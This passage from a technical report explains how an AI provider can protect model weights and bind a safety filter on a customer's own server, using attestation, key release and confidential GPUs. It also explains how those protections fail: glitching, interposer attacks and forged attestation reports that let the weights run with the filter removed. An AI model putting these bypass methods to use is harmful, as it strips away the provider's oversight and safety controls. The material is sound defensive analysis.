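Game consoles have to withstand tampering by their owners, so their record is relevant to the bank's provider. Microsoft's Tony Chen explained the design of the Xbox One, released in November 2013, in a security conference talk, *Guarding Against Physical Attacks* (Chen, 2019). According to the talk's abstract, pirates had successfully modified every earlier console, but nobody had cracked the Xbox One to enable piracy in almost six years.

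3mdeb's *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019), an account of a similar talk that year, gives Microsoft's reasoning. The owner can attach equipment to any pin or wire, so the design trusts only the main processor, whose 28-nanometre circuits would cost too much to modify. It treats everything from the disk or memory as suspect. Each start-up stage can reach only the keys it needs, and those keys become inaccessible when the stage ends. Microsoft aimed to make an attack cost more than ten games, or about $600, rather than to achieve perfect security.

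After a break, Microsoft could also replace every layer except the boot ROM, the first code to run, which is part of the chip itself. The keys changed between versions, so breaking one version did not let an attacker decrypt the next, according to the abstract of Markus Gaasedelen's RE//verse conference talk *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026).

Gaasedelen broke the boot ROM more than twelve years after the console's release. He used voltage glitching, cutting the processor's supply voltage for a tiny fraction of a second so that it skips or garbles an instruction. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* describes the ROM as about 64 kilobytes, with random delays to make precise timing difficult. The attack needs two faults in one start-up. The first leaves the memory protection switched off, and the second diverts the processor to the attacker's code. Each succeeds about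 1% of the time, so both succeed in about one attempt in 10,000. If each attempt took a second, a successful attack would take under three hours on average, but finding the right settings took millions of trial runs.

Jacobs's *Hacker unveils exploit that cracks the "unbreakable" Xbox One* reports that Gaasedelen built his own instruments to observe what the chip was doing. The attack gives full control of every layer above the ROM, and no software update can fix the flaw because the ROM code is part of the silicon and can't be rewritten.

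TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked* (2026) says the attack works only on the original model. Microsoft later improved the hardware. A slide in Weston's *Hardening With Hardware* (2018) lists protection against voltage glitching as a feature of the later Xbox One X.

Gaasedelen's break was the first of this kind to become public, but there may have been an earlier one. According to 3mdeb, Chen said in 2019 that a group had bought several consoles, stripped the chip layer by layer to study it, and worked out where to drill to disable its protections. This attack requires a laboratory and apparently never reached ordinary players. The design worked for Microsoft's purpose, since the company had already replaced the Xbox One with a newer console in 2020.

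Permanent boot code can also contain ordinary programming mistakes. *Fusee Gelee*, a vulnerability report on NVIDIA's Tegra processors, describes a flaw that lets an attacker run code before the chip has locked anything down, and notes that the boot code cannot be changed on devices already delivered. A provider that relies on a boot ROM therefore depends on its code having had no such flaws when the chip was made.

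### Tesla's paid features

Tesla sells some features as software unlocks for hardware already in the car. The abstract of Black Hat's *Jailbreaking an Electric Vehicle in 2023* (2023) mentions faster acceleration and heated rear seats. An owner who bypasses the lock saves money, as the bank would by removing its licence check.

Werling and colleagues call Tesla's boot design a good example. In 2014, Tesla's cars had fixed passwords and no code signing. By 2023, the researchers could not break the signed boot chain in software, so they used a voltage glitch to make the AMD processor accept their own root key. They could then sign altered versions of everything above it in the chain. In *Tesla Jailbreak Unlocks Theft of In-Car Paid Features* (2023), Werling says the attack takes some knowledge of electronics, a soldering iron and about $100 of extra hardware. The researchers had told AMD about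 the processor weakness in 2021, two years before they presented the attack on the car.

The altered software lasts only until the next restart, when the owner has to repeat the glitch. But the list of paid features is on a separate chip, and changes to it survive a restart. The researchers switched on the rear seat heaters by editing that list.

No update can stop the glitch, but Tesla could still protect the seat heaters. From software release 2022.44, the separate chip accepts a change to the seat-heater setting only with a valid signature, so an attacker who controls the infotainment computer would also need a flaw in that chip to change it.

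The bank's provider could not repair its system so easily. A seat heater depends on the second chip for as long as the owner uses it, but the bank's administrator would need only one successful start to copy the weights.

### Opening a firmware TPM

Some TPMs are separate chips. Others, called firmware TPMs, are programs that run in a protected part of the main processor. Jacob and colleagues attacked AMD's firmware TPM, which stores its data encrypted on a flash chip on the motherboard. The TPM derives the keys to that data from a secret unique to each processor. The researchers used a voltage glitch to extract what they needed to derive the same keys, which let them read everything the TPM protected.

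The register values made no difference because a TPM encrypts the sealed key under its own storage keys, not under those values. When software asks for the key, the TPM compares the registers with the approved values and releases the key if they match. Sealing is therefore a yes-or-no check of the kind a customer can remove from an ordinary launcher. It is stronger because it runs inside the TPM, which the customer supposedly cannot reach, but it fails once someone obtains the TPM's storage keys.

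The parts cost about $195, more than half of it for test probes. With practice, the researchers needed two to three hours for a new machine. Once they had a processor's secret, they could return later and take about 15 minutes to open whatever its TPM had sealed. They confirmed the attack on three desktop and laptop systems with AMD Zen 2 and Zen 3 processors. The bank's server would have a different processor, but researchers had first shown the underlying glitch on AMD's Epyc server chips.

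Manufacturers have fixed other TPM flaws with software updates. AMD fixed a programming error in its firmware TPM, and Intel and STMicroelectronics both fixed TPMs whose signing times leaked information about secret keys. Jacob and colleagues say that stopping the glitch, however, requires changes to the processor's hardware or its permanent boot code. They mention that Intel has added circuits that detect such faults.

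A separate TPM chip would have resisted this attack. In 2023, Jacob and colleagues knew of no case in which anyone had extracted such a chip's full contents, although an attacker may be able to read a key on the wires between the chip and the processor when the chip releases it. They recommend making a password part of the encryption, so that an attacker who breaks the TPM still needs the password. This protects a stolen laptop if its owner keeps the password secret, but on the bank's server the provider would have to supply the password at every restart to a machine the customer controls.

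### The price of an attack and the value of the model

Microsoft's $600 target suited a console, because an owner who broke in saved the price of some games. The 140 GB of weights on the bank's server may have cost millions of dollars to train, and an attacker needs to copy them only once. Needing $200 of parts and an afternoon's work is no obstacle to stealing something that valuable. Even a custom-built attack like Gaasedelen's could be worth the expense to a competitor or a foreign government.

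Such efforts may also be getting easier. Mirchandani (2026), in *Nintendo Switch 2 jailbreak breakthrough shows what AI can do*, reports that someone has broken into Nintendo's newest console, with limitations, about sixteen months after its release and with help from OpenAI's coding tool Codex. Hawking (2026), in *The Jailbreak Floodgates Are Opening for Sony's Playstation*, suggests that AI may also be behind a recent run of PlayStation breaks. The evidence is thin, since neither report measures how much work the tools saved. But the Xbox One lasted twelve years when people did nearly all of this work by hand, so a provider should be careful about expecting the same from a machine it installs now.

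Boot protections are more useful against the intruder who has stolen an administrator's password. On a locked appliance with a sealed key, the intruder cannot replace the launcher remotely, and a voltage glitch requires someone to open the case and attach probes to the circuit board. The intruder would have to find a flaw in the signed software instead, and the provider can fix such a flaw with an update, provided the bank installs it.

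## Releasing the model's key only to verified hardware and software

Sealing a key in a TPM leaves it on the customer's machine, where an attacker who opens the TPM can take it. After the launcher decrypts the weights, they are also in ordinary memory, which an administrator may be able to read. To address both weaknesses, the provider can keep the key in a separate service that releases it only after the server's hardware sends a signed report showing that it is running approved software, a check called remote attestation. That software then decrypts the weights inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), whose memory the administrator cannot read.

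Intel's OpenVINO Security Add-on offered a version of this in 2022 for models that run on the main processor. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, and the French company Mithril Security published a prototype that used secure hardware to keep a model under its owner's control on someone else's machine. Large language models also need GPUs with protected memory, which NVIDIA has offered since its H100.

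### A virtual machine that its host cannot read

A virtual machine is a computer simulated in software, with its own operating system. The physical server it runs on is called the host, and the host's administrator can normally read everything in the virtual machine's memory. In a confidential virtual machine, the processor encrypts that memory with a key that no software can obtain. AMD's version is called SEV-SNP, and Intel's is called TDX.

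The bank's administrator would still run the host and could stop the confidential virtual machine, swap its disk or cut its network, but a copy of its memory would contain only encrypted data.

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and Claude's maker, Anthropic, explains why a model needs a trusted execution environment (TEE). Methods for computing directly on encrypted data are still too slow for AI models, so the weights have to be decrypted somewhere. A TEE keeps the decrypted weights out of reach of the host's operating system and disables debugging features that could reveal or alter a running program. One use the paper lists is installing a model on a customer's premises without sharing the model with the customer.

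The paper requires several guarantees from the "service provider", the organisation that runs the hardware, including that nobody has leaked the secret key the hardware uses to sign its reports. This organisation is a company such as Amazon or Google in a public cloud, but it may be the customer when the hardware is on the customer's premises. The company that supplies the bank's model can't accept the bank's own assurance that its hardware can be trusted, so it has to rely on the companies that made the chips.

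### Extending the protection to the GPUs

The bank's model runs on eight GPUs, so protecting the main processor achieves little unless the weights are also encrypted on their way to the GPUs. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a design in which the main processor passes the encrypted weights to the GPU, and only the GPU can decrypt them. NVIDIA's blueprint for on-premises models instead uses two TEEs, a confidential virtual machine and the GPU. The virtual machine decrypts the weights and encrypts them again for the GPU, which decrypts them into its own protected memory. Red Hat (2026) explains that dedicated hardware encrypts these transfers and that only the two TEEs can access the keys. The encryption also detects any change to the data in transit.

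Each GPU has to prove its identity by signing a report on its own state with a private key. NVIDIA puts this key into the chip during manufacture and never exposes it to software, firmware or the host. Intel advises checking the GPU's report together with one from the main processor, because the GPU relies on the processor's TEE to manage the data that passes between them. Even a genuine GPU in confidential mode would not protect the weights if they reached it from an ordinary program whose memory the administrator could read.

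The GPUs also exchange intermediate results while they work. NVIDIA's B200 and B300 servers can encrypt this traffic. On its older eight-GPU H100 and H200 servers, NVIDIA offers a mode that protects all eight GPUs together but leaves the traffic between them unencrypted to improve performance.

Outsiders have limited means of checking how well this works, so a provider has to take part of the design on trust. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) points out that NVIDIA publishes no full specification, so its researchers had to piece together how the H100's generation works from scattered sources and their own experiments.

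### How the bank's server gets the key

NVIDIA has published a reference architecture, a blueprint for other companies to build from, for running a provider's secret model on a customer's own servers. NVIDIA last updated it in June 2026. The provider delivers the encrypted weights and an image, which contains all the software for the virtual machine, from its operating system to the program that runs the model. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* lists the steps. At the bank, they would look like this:

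| Step | Who controls it |
|---|---|
| Build and sign the image, encrypt the weights, and set the conditions for releasing the key | The provider |
| Prepare the server and start the image | The bank's administrators |
| Send the virtual machine a fresh random number | The verifier |
| Collect signed reports that include this number | The provider's image, using keys inside the processor and GPUs |
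| Check the reports against the approved values | The verifier |
| Release the key if the checks pass | The key service, under the provider's conditions |
| Decrypt the weights in protected memory | The provider's image |
| Send questions to the model | The bank |

A program called the verifier checks the reports. To confirm that a genuine chip signed each report, it follows a chain of certificates from the signature back to the chip's manufacturer and checks that none of the certificates has been revoked. It then compares the measurements in the reports with reference values, which are the hashes of the approved image and firmware. NVIDIA's verifier also rejects a machine if its security features are disabled or its GPU is in an unapproved state.

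The random number prevents the administrator from reusing a good report. A report from Monday contains Monday's number, so it fails on Tuesday, when the verifier sends a different one.

The administrator might instead start the approved image on the approved server, let it pass every check, and try to intercept the key. The Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard from the company OPAQUE, guards against this with a transport key. In a typical arrangement, the virtual machine generates a pair of keys and keeps the private one in protected memory. The public one goes into the signed report, and the key service uses it to encrypt the model's key. The administrator can copy the encrypted key, but only that virtual machine can decrypt it.

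The reports from the processor and the GPUs must be linked in a similar way. Otherwise, an attacker could combine a report from a genuine confidential virtual machine with one from a GPU in another server. *TDX+C-GPU EAR profile* (Kostal, 2026) proposes a format for combined results on Microsoft's Azure cloud, for use when someone must confirm that all the parts belong together before releasing a key.

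The provider can withdraw this key, unlike a key sealed in a TPM. NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* includes a test in which the provider disables the key and the model fails to start. But attestation usually happens only once, at start-up, so a server that is already running would continue. The image therefore also needs a lease, or a licence check that it repeats while the model runs.

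As with a sealed key, the provider also has some influence over the bank's maintenance. After a firmware or driver update, NVIDIA's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* requires new reference values before the key service releases a production key.

### Making the filter a condition of the key

Key release can enforce the use of a safety filter. The provider builds the filter into the image and approves only that image's measurement. If the administrator deletes the filter, the measurement changes and the key service does not release the key. The altered image may still start, but it cannot decrypt the weights.

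NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle* explains that changing the drivers, the model server or any relevant setting changes the image's measurement, and therefore which keys the image can get. The provider builds the image and can include a safety filter in it. NVIDIA does not list one among the image's contents, since the blueprint is for protecting the weights and the customer's data.

The measurement has to cover everything the filter depends on. If the image contains the filter program but loads the filter's weights from the bank's disk, the administrator could replace the weights file with a model that approves every request, and the image's measurement would not change. To prevent this, the provider can put the file's hash in the image and have the launcher reject any file that doesn't match. The measurement also has to cover the filter's settings. For example, if the filter blocks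 requests with a danger score above 0.8, someone who can change the threshold to 1 can stop it from blocking anything.

The filter must also be impossible to bypass. If the model server accepts requests on a second network port, the administrator can send questions there and avoid the filter even while it is running. The documentation for NVFlare, NVIDIA's software for training models across several organisations, warns that putting an application in a confidential virtual machine is not enough if someone can get into the machine or modify the application. NVIDIA's blueprint disables remote login but allows a separately approved "break-glass" route for emergencies. The provider would have to ensure that nobody could use that route to bypass the filter.

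Many companies put filters in a gateway, a program that receives requests from staff and forwards them to the model. In NVIDIA's blueprint, the gateway is outside the measured image and follows the customer's policy. A filter there can protect the bank from its employees, but it can't restrict the bank's administrator, who can change the gateway without affecting the measurement.

Binding the filter also lets the provider enforce updates. The provider can approve a new image and withdraw approval of the old one, which then gets no key the next time it starts. NVIDIA recommends preserving the old reference values so that the customer can roll back a faulty update. As long as the key service still accepts those values, the bank can also roll back to a weaker filter.

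The image can include a licence check in the same way, and the key service can withhold the key from a customer whose licence has expired. The bank could still use snapshot rollback to evade a cap of one million requests if the image stores its count on the bank's disk, so the count must be kept in a hardware counter or in the key service.

A compulsory log is harder to enforce. The image could encrypt a record of every exchange and save it to the bank's disk, but the bank could delete the record or refuse to hand it over. The provider could make the image stop answering unless the provider's server acknowledges each record, but that would send details of the bank's questions to an outsider, which customers often install the model themselves to avoid. NVIDIA's *Required Capabilities* calls for a log of attestations and key releases that contains no prompts or answers, so it shows which image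 received the key but not how people used the model.

### What the signed report proves

A successful check shows that genuine hardware loaded a particular software image with particular settings, provided nobody has broken the hardware's protection. If the provider has also left no way to alter the running system, the check is good evidence that every request passes through the filter.

The measurement identifies the filter but doesn't test whether it catches what it should. Suppose each rewording of a forbidden request has an independent 1 in 100 chance of getting past the filter. Someone who tries 100 rewordings then has a 63% chance of getting at least one through, and the measurement stays the same throughout.

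Attestation does not detect flaws in the software image. The bank's administrator cannot log in to the virtual machine but can send requests to its public address. A carefully constructed request might exploit a bug in the model server, and the administrator would then control a program that already has the decrypted weights. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* explicitly excludes vulnerable model-serving code, physical attacks, and attacks that infer secrets from side effects such as timing.

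Those exclusions matter most for dangerous models. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a RAND report that strongly recommends confidential computing for models whose theft could do great harm. RAND calls for experts to audit the code inside the TEE and for the TEE to withstand physical attacks. NVIDIA's blueprint leaves the image's security to the provider and does not guarantee protection against physical attacks, so following it alone does not meet these requirements.

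Nor does attestation show that every permitted use is harmless, since an unaltered filter can still miss misuse spread over many ordinary-looking requests.

The bank also has reason to want evidence, because it is installing another company's closed system on its network. NVIDIA warns that its design does not protect against a malicious image from the model provider. The bank can block the image's outgoing connections and ask for an independent audit. It can also ask for a reproducible build, which lets an auditor rebuild the image from its source code and confirm that the hash matches. Cohere, another AI company, lets customers of one of its encrypted services check the deployment themselves. A program in the customer's environment sends the deployment a random number and verifies the reports it returns.

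A regulator might want proof that a particular answer passed through the filter. The attestation report made at start-up can't provide this because it doesn't identify individual answers. The software image could instead sign each answer with a private key created inside the TEE and include the matching public key in its attestation report. The regulator could then confirm that the answer came from the image with the filter, but not that the filter made the right decision.

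### When the server has no outside connection

In NVIDIA's blueprint, the key service runs on the customer's premises. The provider uploads its keys and conditions there, so the server can start without contacting the provider. The model can therefore run on an air-gapped network, but only if the bank's administrators cannot control the key service.

NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* describes a version that uses products from the security company Fortanix for attestation and key management. These products can run as an online service or on the customer's premises. NVIDIA specifies that the provider should control the conditions for releasing the model's key, while the customer controls the infrastructure. Its threat model does not cover a compromised administrator of the verifier or key service. If a bank employee administers either one and can add a measurement to the approved list,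 the bank can approve an image without a filter. That image would get the key even though the processor and GPUs were working as designed.

The main choices are:

| Who runs the verifier and key service | How the server restarts | How the bank could get around the check |
|---|---|---|
| The provider, online | It contacts the provider | It would have to break the image or the server's hardware |
| The provider, with messages carried by hand | Someone takes the report out and brings the encrypted key back | The same |
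| The provider, through a locked device at the bank | It contacts the device | It could also attack the device or keep it out of date |
| The bank | It contacts the bank's own service | It could approve any image it liked |

Carrying messages by hand gives the provider the most control over an air-gapped server, but it is slow. The private transport key exists only in the virtual machine's memory, so every restart erases it and makes the previous encrypted reply useless. After a power cut on Friday evening, the bank might have no model until someone could reach the provider.

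The provider could avoid the journey by using a locked device, such as a hardware security module, which stores keys and is built to resist tampering. The provider would keep the administrator credentials. Alternatively, the provider could run the key service in another confidential virtual machine. But something has to verify that machine before it receives the keys, so the provider would still need to take part at least once.

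Air-gapped servers also make it harder to check for revoked certificates. Someone who extracts the signing key from a GPU can forge that GPU's reports until the manufacturer revokes its certificate and the verifier receives notice. NVIDIA's *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)* describes using NVIDIA's cloud services to verify reports, supply reference values and check revocation, but an air-gapped server cannot reach those services. NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* offers a local verifier as an alternative, and the blueprint instructs isolated sites to store the reference values in advance.

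A customer could keep using a revoked chip by not importing the new revocation list. The provider can discourage this by giving each list an expiry date, because NVIDIA's verifier does not approve a machine when the list is missing or out of date. If a list lasts 30 days, a newly revoked chip can pass for at most 30 more days. The expiry date would also prevent an honest bank from restarting its model if the new list arrived late.

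An expiry date helps only if the bank cannot set the verifier's clock. The provider also has to protect the key service against snapshot rollback. Otherwise, the administrator could restore a copy of the service saved before the provider withdrew an old image, and the restored service would approve that image again.

### The Weight Custody Manifest

OPAQUE, which sells confidential computing, released the Weight Custody Manifest in September 2026. A model's builder uses it to sign the conditions for decrypting the model's weights, and can withdraw access if those conditions change. Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, told Help Net Security that the new standard "protects the model from the customer", whereas confidential AI has so far protected the customer from the model.

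The release is a preview for developers, with a specification, a software toolkit and 91 tests. The tests use invented evidence and certificates to check whether an implementation follows the protocol, but they skip the cryptographic verification of GPU reports. An implementation that accepts forged GPU reports could therefore pass all 91.

The public demonstration is even less like an installation at a bank. It uses a placeholder instead of a real key, and it runs the key service and the model's software in the same unprotected process, so it cannot show that either is safe from an administrator.

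OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on real hardware, including an NVIDIA H100, and on separate AMD and Intel servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. These runs are better evidence that the protocol works with genuine chips, but they do not test what happens when the building's owner is trying to defeat it.

The bank's provider would have to test the actual server. NVIDIA suggests acceptance tests that use a sample key of no value. The tester tries an unapproved image, changes the launch settings and switches off the GPU's confidential mode, and the server should not receive the key in any of these cases. A provider that wanted a binding filter could also test removing the filter and trying to reach the model directly.

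### Hardware options and running costs

NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists versions of the technology for virtual machines, software containers and dedicated "bare-metal" servers. In the bare-metal version, the model's owner operates and verifies the server on the customer's premises. The bank's administrators would then no longer control the host, although the machine would still be in the bank's building.

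The hardware may limit which models a provider can install. NVIDIA and Fortanix validated their design on a Dell server with eight GPUs, each with about 96 GB of memory. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* lists a single-GPU mode for this server. The bank's 140 GB model would fit on one of these GPUs only if the provider compressed it, for example to 70 GB by storing each weight in one byte. NVIDIA's B200 and B300 servers can run one confidential model across up to eight GPUs.

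Confidential computing slows the model down, though estimates of the loss vary. NVIDIA advertises up to 98% of normal performance. Its measurements on a B300 server running a model with 397 billion weights show that the server produces 1.0% to 7.5% fewer words per second. Khan, Asad and Grunseid (2026) also found a loss in the low single digits, in percentage terms, on B200 GPUs, provided the software was configured correctly.

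Yin and Wang (2026), who work for the confidential-computing company Phala, measured losses of 13% to 27% on two kinds of NVIDIA server, including a B300. The GPU's arithmetic ran at almost full speed. Most of the delay came from moving data between the confidential virtual machine and the GPU, because each transfer has a large fixed overhead and transfers must run one after another.

Software that gives the GPU fewer, larger pieces of work incurs the fixed overhead less often, which helps explain why the estimates differ. NVIDIA's engineers had adapted the model server for confidential computing before they tested it. Tinfoil (2026), which also sells confidential computing, found that the delay between words grew by about 1% with adapted software. With unadapted software, it grew by about 30% when the GPU was busy and could more than double when there were few simultaneous requests.

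To get the normal output of eight GPUs, the bank would need the capacity of about 8.6 at a 7.5% loss, or 11 at a 27% loss. These figures assume that the model stays loaded. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (2025) tested a server that kept swapping models in and out, and found that it handled 45% to 70% more work with confidential mode switched off. The bank's server loads one model when it starts, so it would avoid most of that extra slowdown.

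Using NVIDIA's confidential-computing features in production also requires a paid licence from the company, though research and trials are free, according to the edition of its *Reference Implementations* for software containers.

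## How physical possession weakens hardware protection

Key release protects the bank's model only while the hardware's signed reports are genuine and its protected memory stays unreadable. NVIDIA's blueprint for servers in the customer's own building specifies that whoever runs the host machine must not get the unencrypted weights, the model's keys or the decrypted memory. But its threat model excludes physical attacks and side channels (traces such as timing that indirectly reveal secrets). The blueprint therefore covers what the bank's administrators can do through software, but not physical tampering with the server.

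Intel considers attacks on the wires between processor and memory outside the scope of its memory encryption. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no countermeasures. In 2025, researchers demonstrated three such attacks, each using equipment that cost less than $1,000.

### How encrypted memory leaks information

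A server's main memory is on separate modules that plug into the motherboard. A TEE encrypts the data it sends to them. Someone who puts a small circuit board, called an interposer, between a module and its socket can record this traffic, but sees only ciphertext.

On current servers, writing the same data to the same address produces the same ciphertext as long as the encryption key doesn't change. Suppose a program stores a yes-or-no answer at one address and updates it every second. An observer who records the ciphertexts 83, 83, 17 and 83 can't decrypt them, but knows that only the third answer was different. If they learn that the first answer was "yes", they can work out the other three. For data with more possible values, the observer can gradually build a dictionary of ciphertexts and their meanings. When software signs something, some of the values it handles depend on its secret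 signing key, so repeated ciphertexts can reveal that key.

Intel's TEE for PCs, an early version of SGX, did not have this weakness. Its ciphertext changed with every write, and a tree of counters let the processor detect altered or outdated data. *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2021) explains why Intel dropped the tree on servers. Each extra level lets the tree cover eight times as much memory, but the processor has to fetch the levels from memory, which slows programs down. Intel wanted to increase the protected memory from 512 MB to one terabyte, a 2,048-fold increase that would have taken four more levels.

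Johnson and colleagues, who all worked at Intel, call this a trade-off between performance and security. They say the server version does not stop hardware attacks that alter memory or restore its old contents. It keeps data secret from a hardware attacker only if the attacker sees each ciphertext once, not as the data changes. An attacker with an interposer in a running server can watch the encrypted data change for as long as the device is there.

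### Three attacks on server memory

*TEE.fail*, which appeared at the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, is the most relevant of the three attacks to new servers because it works on DDR5, the current generation of memory. The two earlier attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, work on the older DDR4.

| Attack | Memory | Protection attacked | Equipment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 | Intel SGX | Under $1,000 | Recovered a key that signs attestation reports |
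| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Under €50 | Gained access to protected memory |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Under $1,000 | Recovered a key that certifies Intel's attestation reports, and signing keys from inside an AMD confidential virtual machine |

The WireTap and TEE.fail attacks only read the encrypted traffic. *TEE.fail* notes that earlier work put the cost of a set-up for doing this at about $170,000. Chuang, Seto and colleagues built theirs from second-hand parts with tweezers and a simple soldering iron. The Intel machines they attacked had the status "UpToDate", the best rating that Intel's attestation gives, so a provider that required fully updated machines would have accepted them.

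*New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) points out that the attacker also needs control of the host operating system's kernel. This would be a serious obstacle for a burglar, but the bank's administrators already have that control. Schneier says the attack takes three minutes. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, gives a time of about 15 minutes, compared with up to 45 for WireTap. Neither figure for this attack includes the time needed to develop the method.

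The Battering RAM attack interferes with memory rather than only observing it. If a protected and an unprotected address lead to the same physical location, software can use the unprotected address to reach the protected data. Johnson and colleagues wrote that, in some cases, no hardware could detect this while the server was running. Intel therefore has the server check for duplicate addresses when it starts. According to The Hacker News (2025), the attack's interposer behaves normally during this check, then redirects addresses when the attacker flips a switch. PlayStation owners evaded the console's disc check in the same way, by swapping discs after the check had finished.

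Battering RAM follows BadRAM, a related attack that the same team showed in 2024. KU Leuven, one of the two universities involved, says Intel and AMD responded to BadRAM with software fixes, which Battering RAM's interposer bypasses.

As a partial defence against this kind of interference, some newer Intel processors can store a short authentication code with each piece of memory and reject data that doesn't match its code. The codes take up space normally used to correct memory errors, which makes the server somewhat less reliable (Intel, 2026). They make it harder to alter or move data, but they don't stop someone from reading repeated ciphertexts, which is all that TEE.fail requires.

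AMD's newest server processors have a feature that hides ciphertext from the host's software. Chuang and colleagues still recovered signing keys from a confidential virtual machine on one of them, because the feature does not hide the signals on the wires.

### Why a forged report is worse than a leaked model

Copying the 140 GB of weights out of one server gives an attacker one model, but extracting the server's attestation key lets them sign a report describing any software. According to the essay by Ritual's engineer, the TEE.fail team forged a report with nonsensical measurements that still passed with Intel's highest rating.

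The bank could use such a key to sign a false report from an ordinary program with no protected memory. The report identifies the program as the approved image with the safety filter and includes a transport key that the program has just created. The provider's key service accepts the signature and measurements and encrypts the model's key for that program. The bank can then decrypt the weights and run them without the filter.

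The provider also requires a report from the GPU, but this may not help. Chuang and colleagues passed off an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own. They did not need to extract a key from the GPU, because a verifier relies on the main processor's report to show that the GPU is connected to a protected virtual machine, and they had forged that report. They ran two applications that used software from the confidential-computing company Phala outside any TEE while passing NVIDIA's attestation. One of the applications was a front end for a language model. NVIDIA's on-premises blueprint may link the two reports more tightly, but any link made by software in the virtual machine still depends on the main processor's report.

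After the first theft, the bank can also get the key to the provider's next model without opening the server again. Other providers that accept the same processor are exposed too. The licence check, the usage limit and the rule that only an approved version may run all depend on the provider knowing what software is running, so the bank could bypass them while the provider's records showed only successful checks.

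The forged reports pass as genuine until somebody notices and the manufacturer revokes the processor's certificate. But the stolen key belongs to one identifiable processor, so the forged reports can all be traced to the bank's server. If the model later appeared on the internet, the provider could check which servers had received the model's key, but with 20 customers, all of them would be suspects.

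Replacing the processor's certificate would not fix the underlying weakness. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that a microcode update (a change to the processor's low-level instructions) cannot alter the memory encryption on existing processors, so the researchers expect interposer attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future. A new processor could use encryption that never repeats a ciphertext, but its designers would again have to protect a terabyte of memory without slowing it too much. In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) thinks it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix.

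### Why manufacturers exclude physical attacks

The exclusions make more sense for the customers the manufacturers had in mind. Johnson and colleagues were designing for cloud companies that wanted to assure their own customers that the company could not read their data, even if its staff or software misbehaved. In that setting, malicious software is a constant threat, but guards and locked doors keep strangers away from the memory modules.

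The cloud company itself could open its servers, but it has a lot to lose. The essay by Ritual's engineer quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on confidential computing at Google, as saying that one whistleblower could destroy a multi-billion-dollar business. She sees confidential computing mainly as a way to make it too expensive for anyone to force a cloud company to hand over customers' data.

A bank that broke into its own server would be breaching a contract with a supplier rather than betraying its customers. The breach could still be costly, but the bank's depositors might not care. The provider therefore can't assume that reputation will deter tampering, as it might with a cloud company, without considering how much the particular customer has to lose.

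Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), a notice about the DDR5 attack, confirms that the company's position has not changed. Intel does not plan to assign WireTap or Battering RAM an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, so a provider that checks only that catalogue for problems with its approved hardware could miss these attacks. Intel advises people who rely on attestation to understand the physical protection of the machines they trust.

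*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) describes the threat model for NVIDIA's confidential GPUs, which includes some physical attacks but not all. It covers an attacker who records or alters the traffic between the processor and the GPU, or who removes the GPU from the server, but not one who opens the chip's package to probe the connections inside.

The exclusion for the H100's memory is easier to accept than the one for main memory. The H100's memory is inside the same package as the GPU, so there is no socket for an interposer. Gu and colleagues say that opening the package is difficult and likely to destroy the chip. The weights are much better protected in the GPU's package than in main memory, but this doesn't matter if the bank can get the decryption key with a forged report.

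### Attacks that need only software

Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted the root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP, without touching the hardware.

AMD had designed these processors to stay secure even if flaws were found in old firmware. Each processor contains a root secret, from which it derives the key that signs its reports. It hashes the root secret repeatedly, and newer firmware gets the result of fewer hashes. In simplified form, firmware version 20 gets the root secret hashed 235 times, and version 21 gets it hashed 234 times. Version 21 can compute version 20's secret by hashing once more, but version 20 would have to reverse a hash to get version 21's. Someone who breaks into version 20 therefore cannot pretend to be running version 21.

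This protection fails if the attacker gets the root secret at the start of the chain. Shen and Qin used a known flaw to run their own code on the processor's security component, then found that AMD had not fully protected the fuses that hold the secret. With the root secret, they could forge a report for any firmware version, including versions that fix the flaw. They told AMD about the first part of the attack in January 2026 and the second in April, and AMD published a notice about the first in May.

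The attacker must fully control the host and be able to replace its firmware, which can often be done over the network through the server's management controller. An intruder with a stolen administrator's password might therefore carry out the attack from another country, whereas TEE.fail requires somebody in the server room. The provider can protect itself by refusing to install models on Milan servers. Requiring the latest firmware would not work, since the attacker can forge a report that shows the latest version.

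Software attacks can also exploit data that the measurement leaves out. The Ritual engineer's essay describes BadAML, an attack presented in 2025. When a virtual machine starts, the host gives it tables that describe the hardware, which can contain small programs. The virtual machine's operating system runs these programs with access to all its memory, including the encrypted part. A malicious host can therefore run its own code in a confidential virtual machine that has passed its checks, unless the measurement covers the tables. The security company Edgeless Systems reproduced the attack on a server with AMD's protection. Intel's TDX can measure the tables if the operator configures it correctly. The bank's provider should add the tables to what the key service checks.

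The security blog Unmitigated Risk lists several other attacks, including CacheWarp (2023), which used only software to break SEV-SNP's protection against altered memory, and HyperTheft (2024), which extracted model weights by observing ciphertext. Manufacturers can often block software attacks with an update, so the number of such attacks is, on its own, a poor measure of how safe an updated server is. But a provider needs a way to make customers install those updates quickly.

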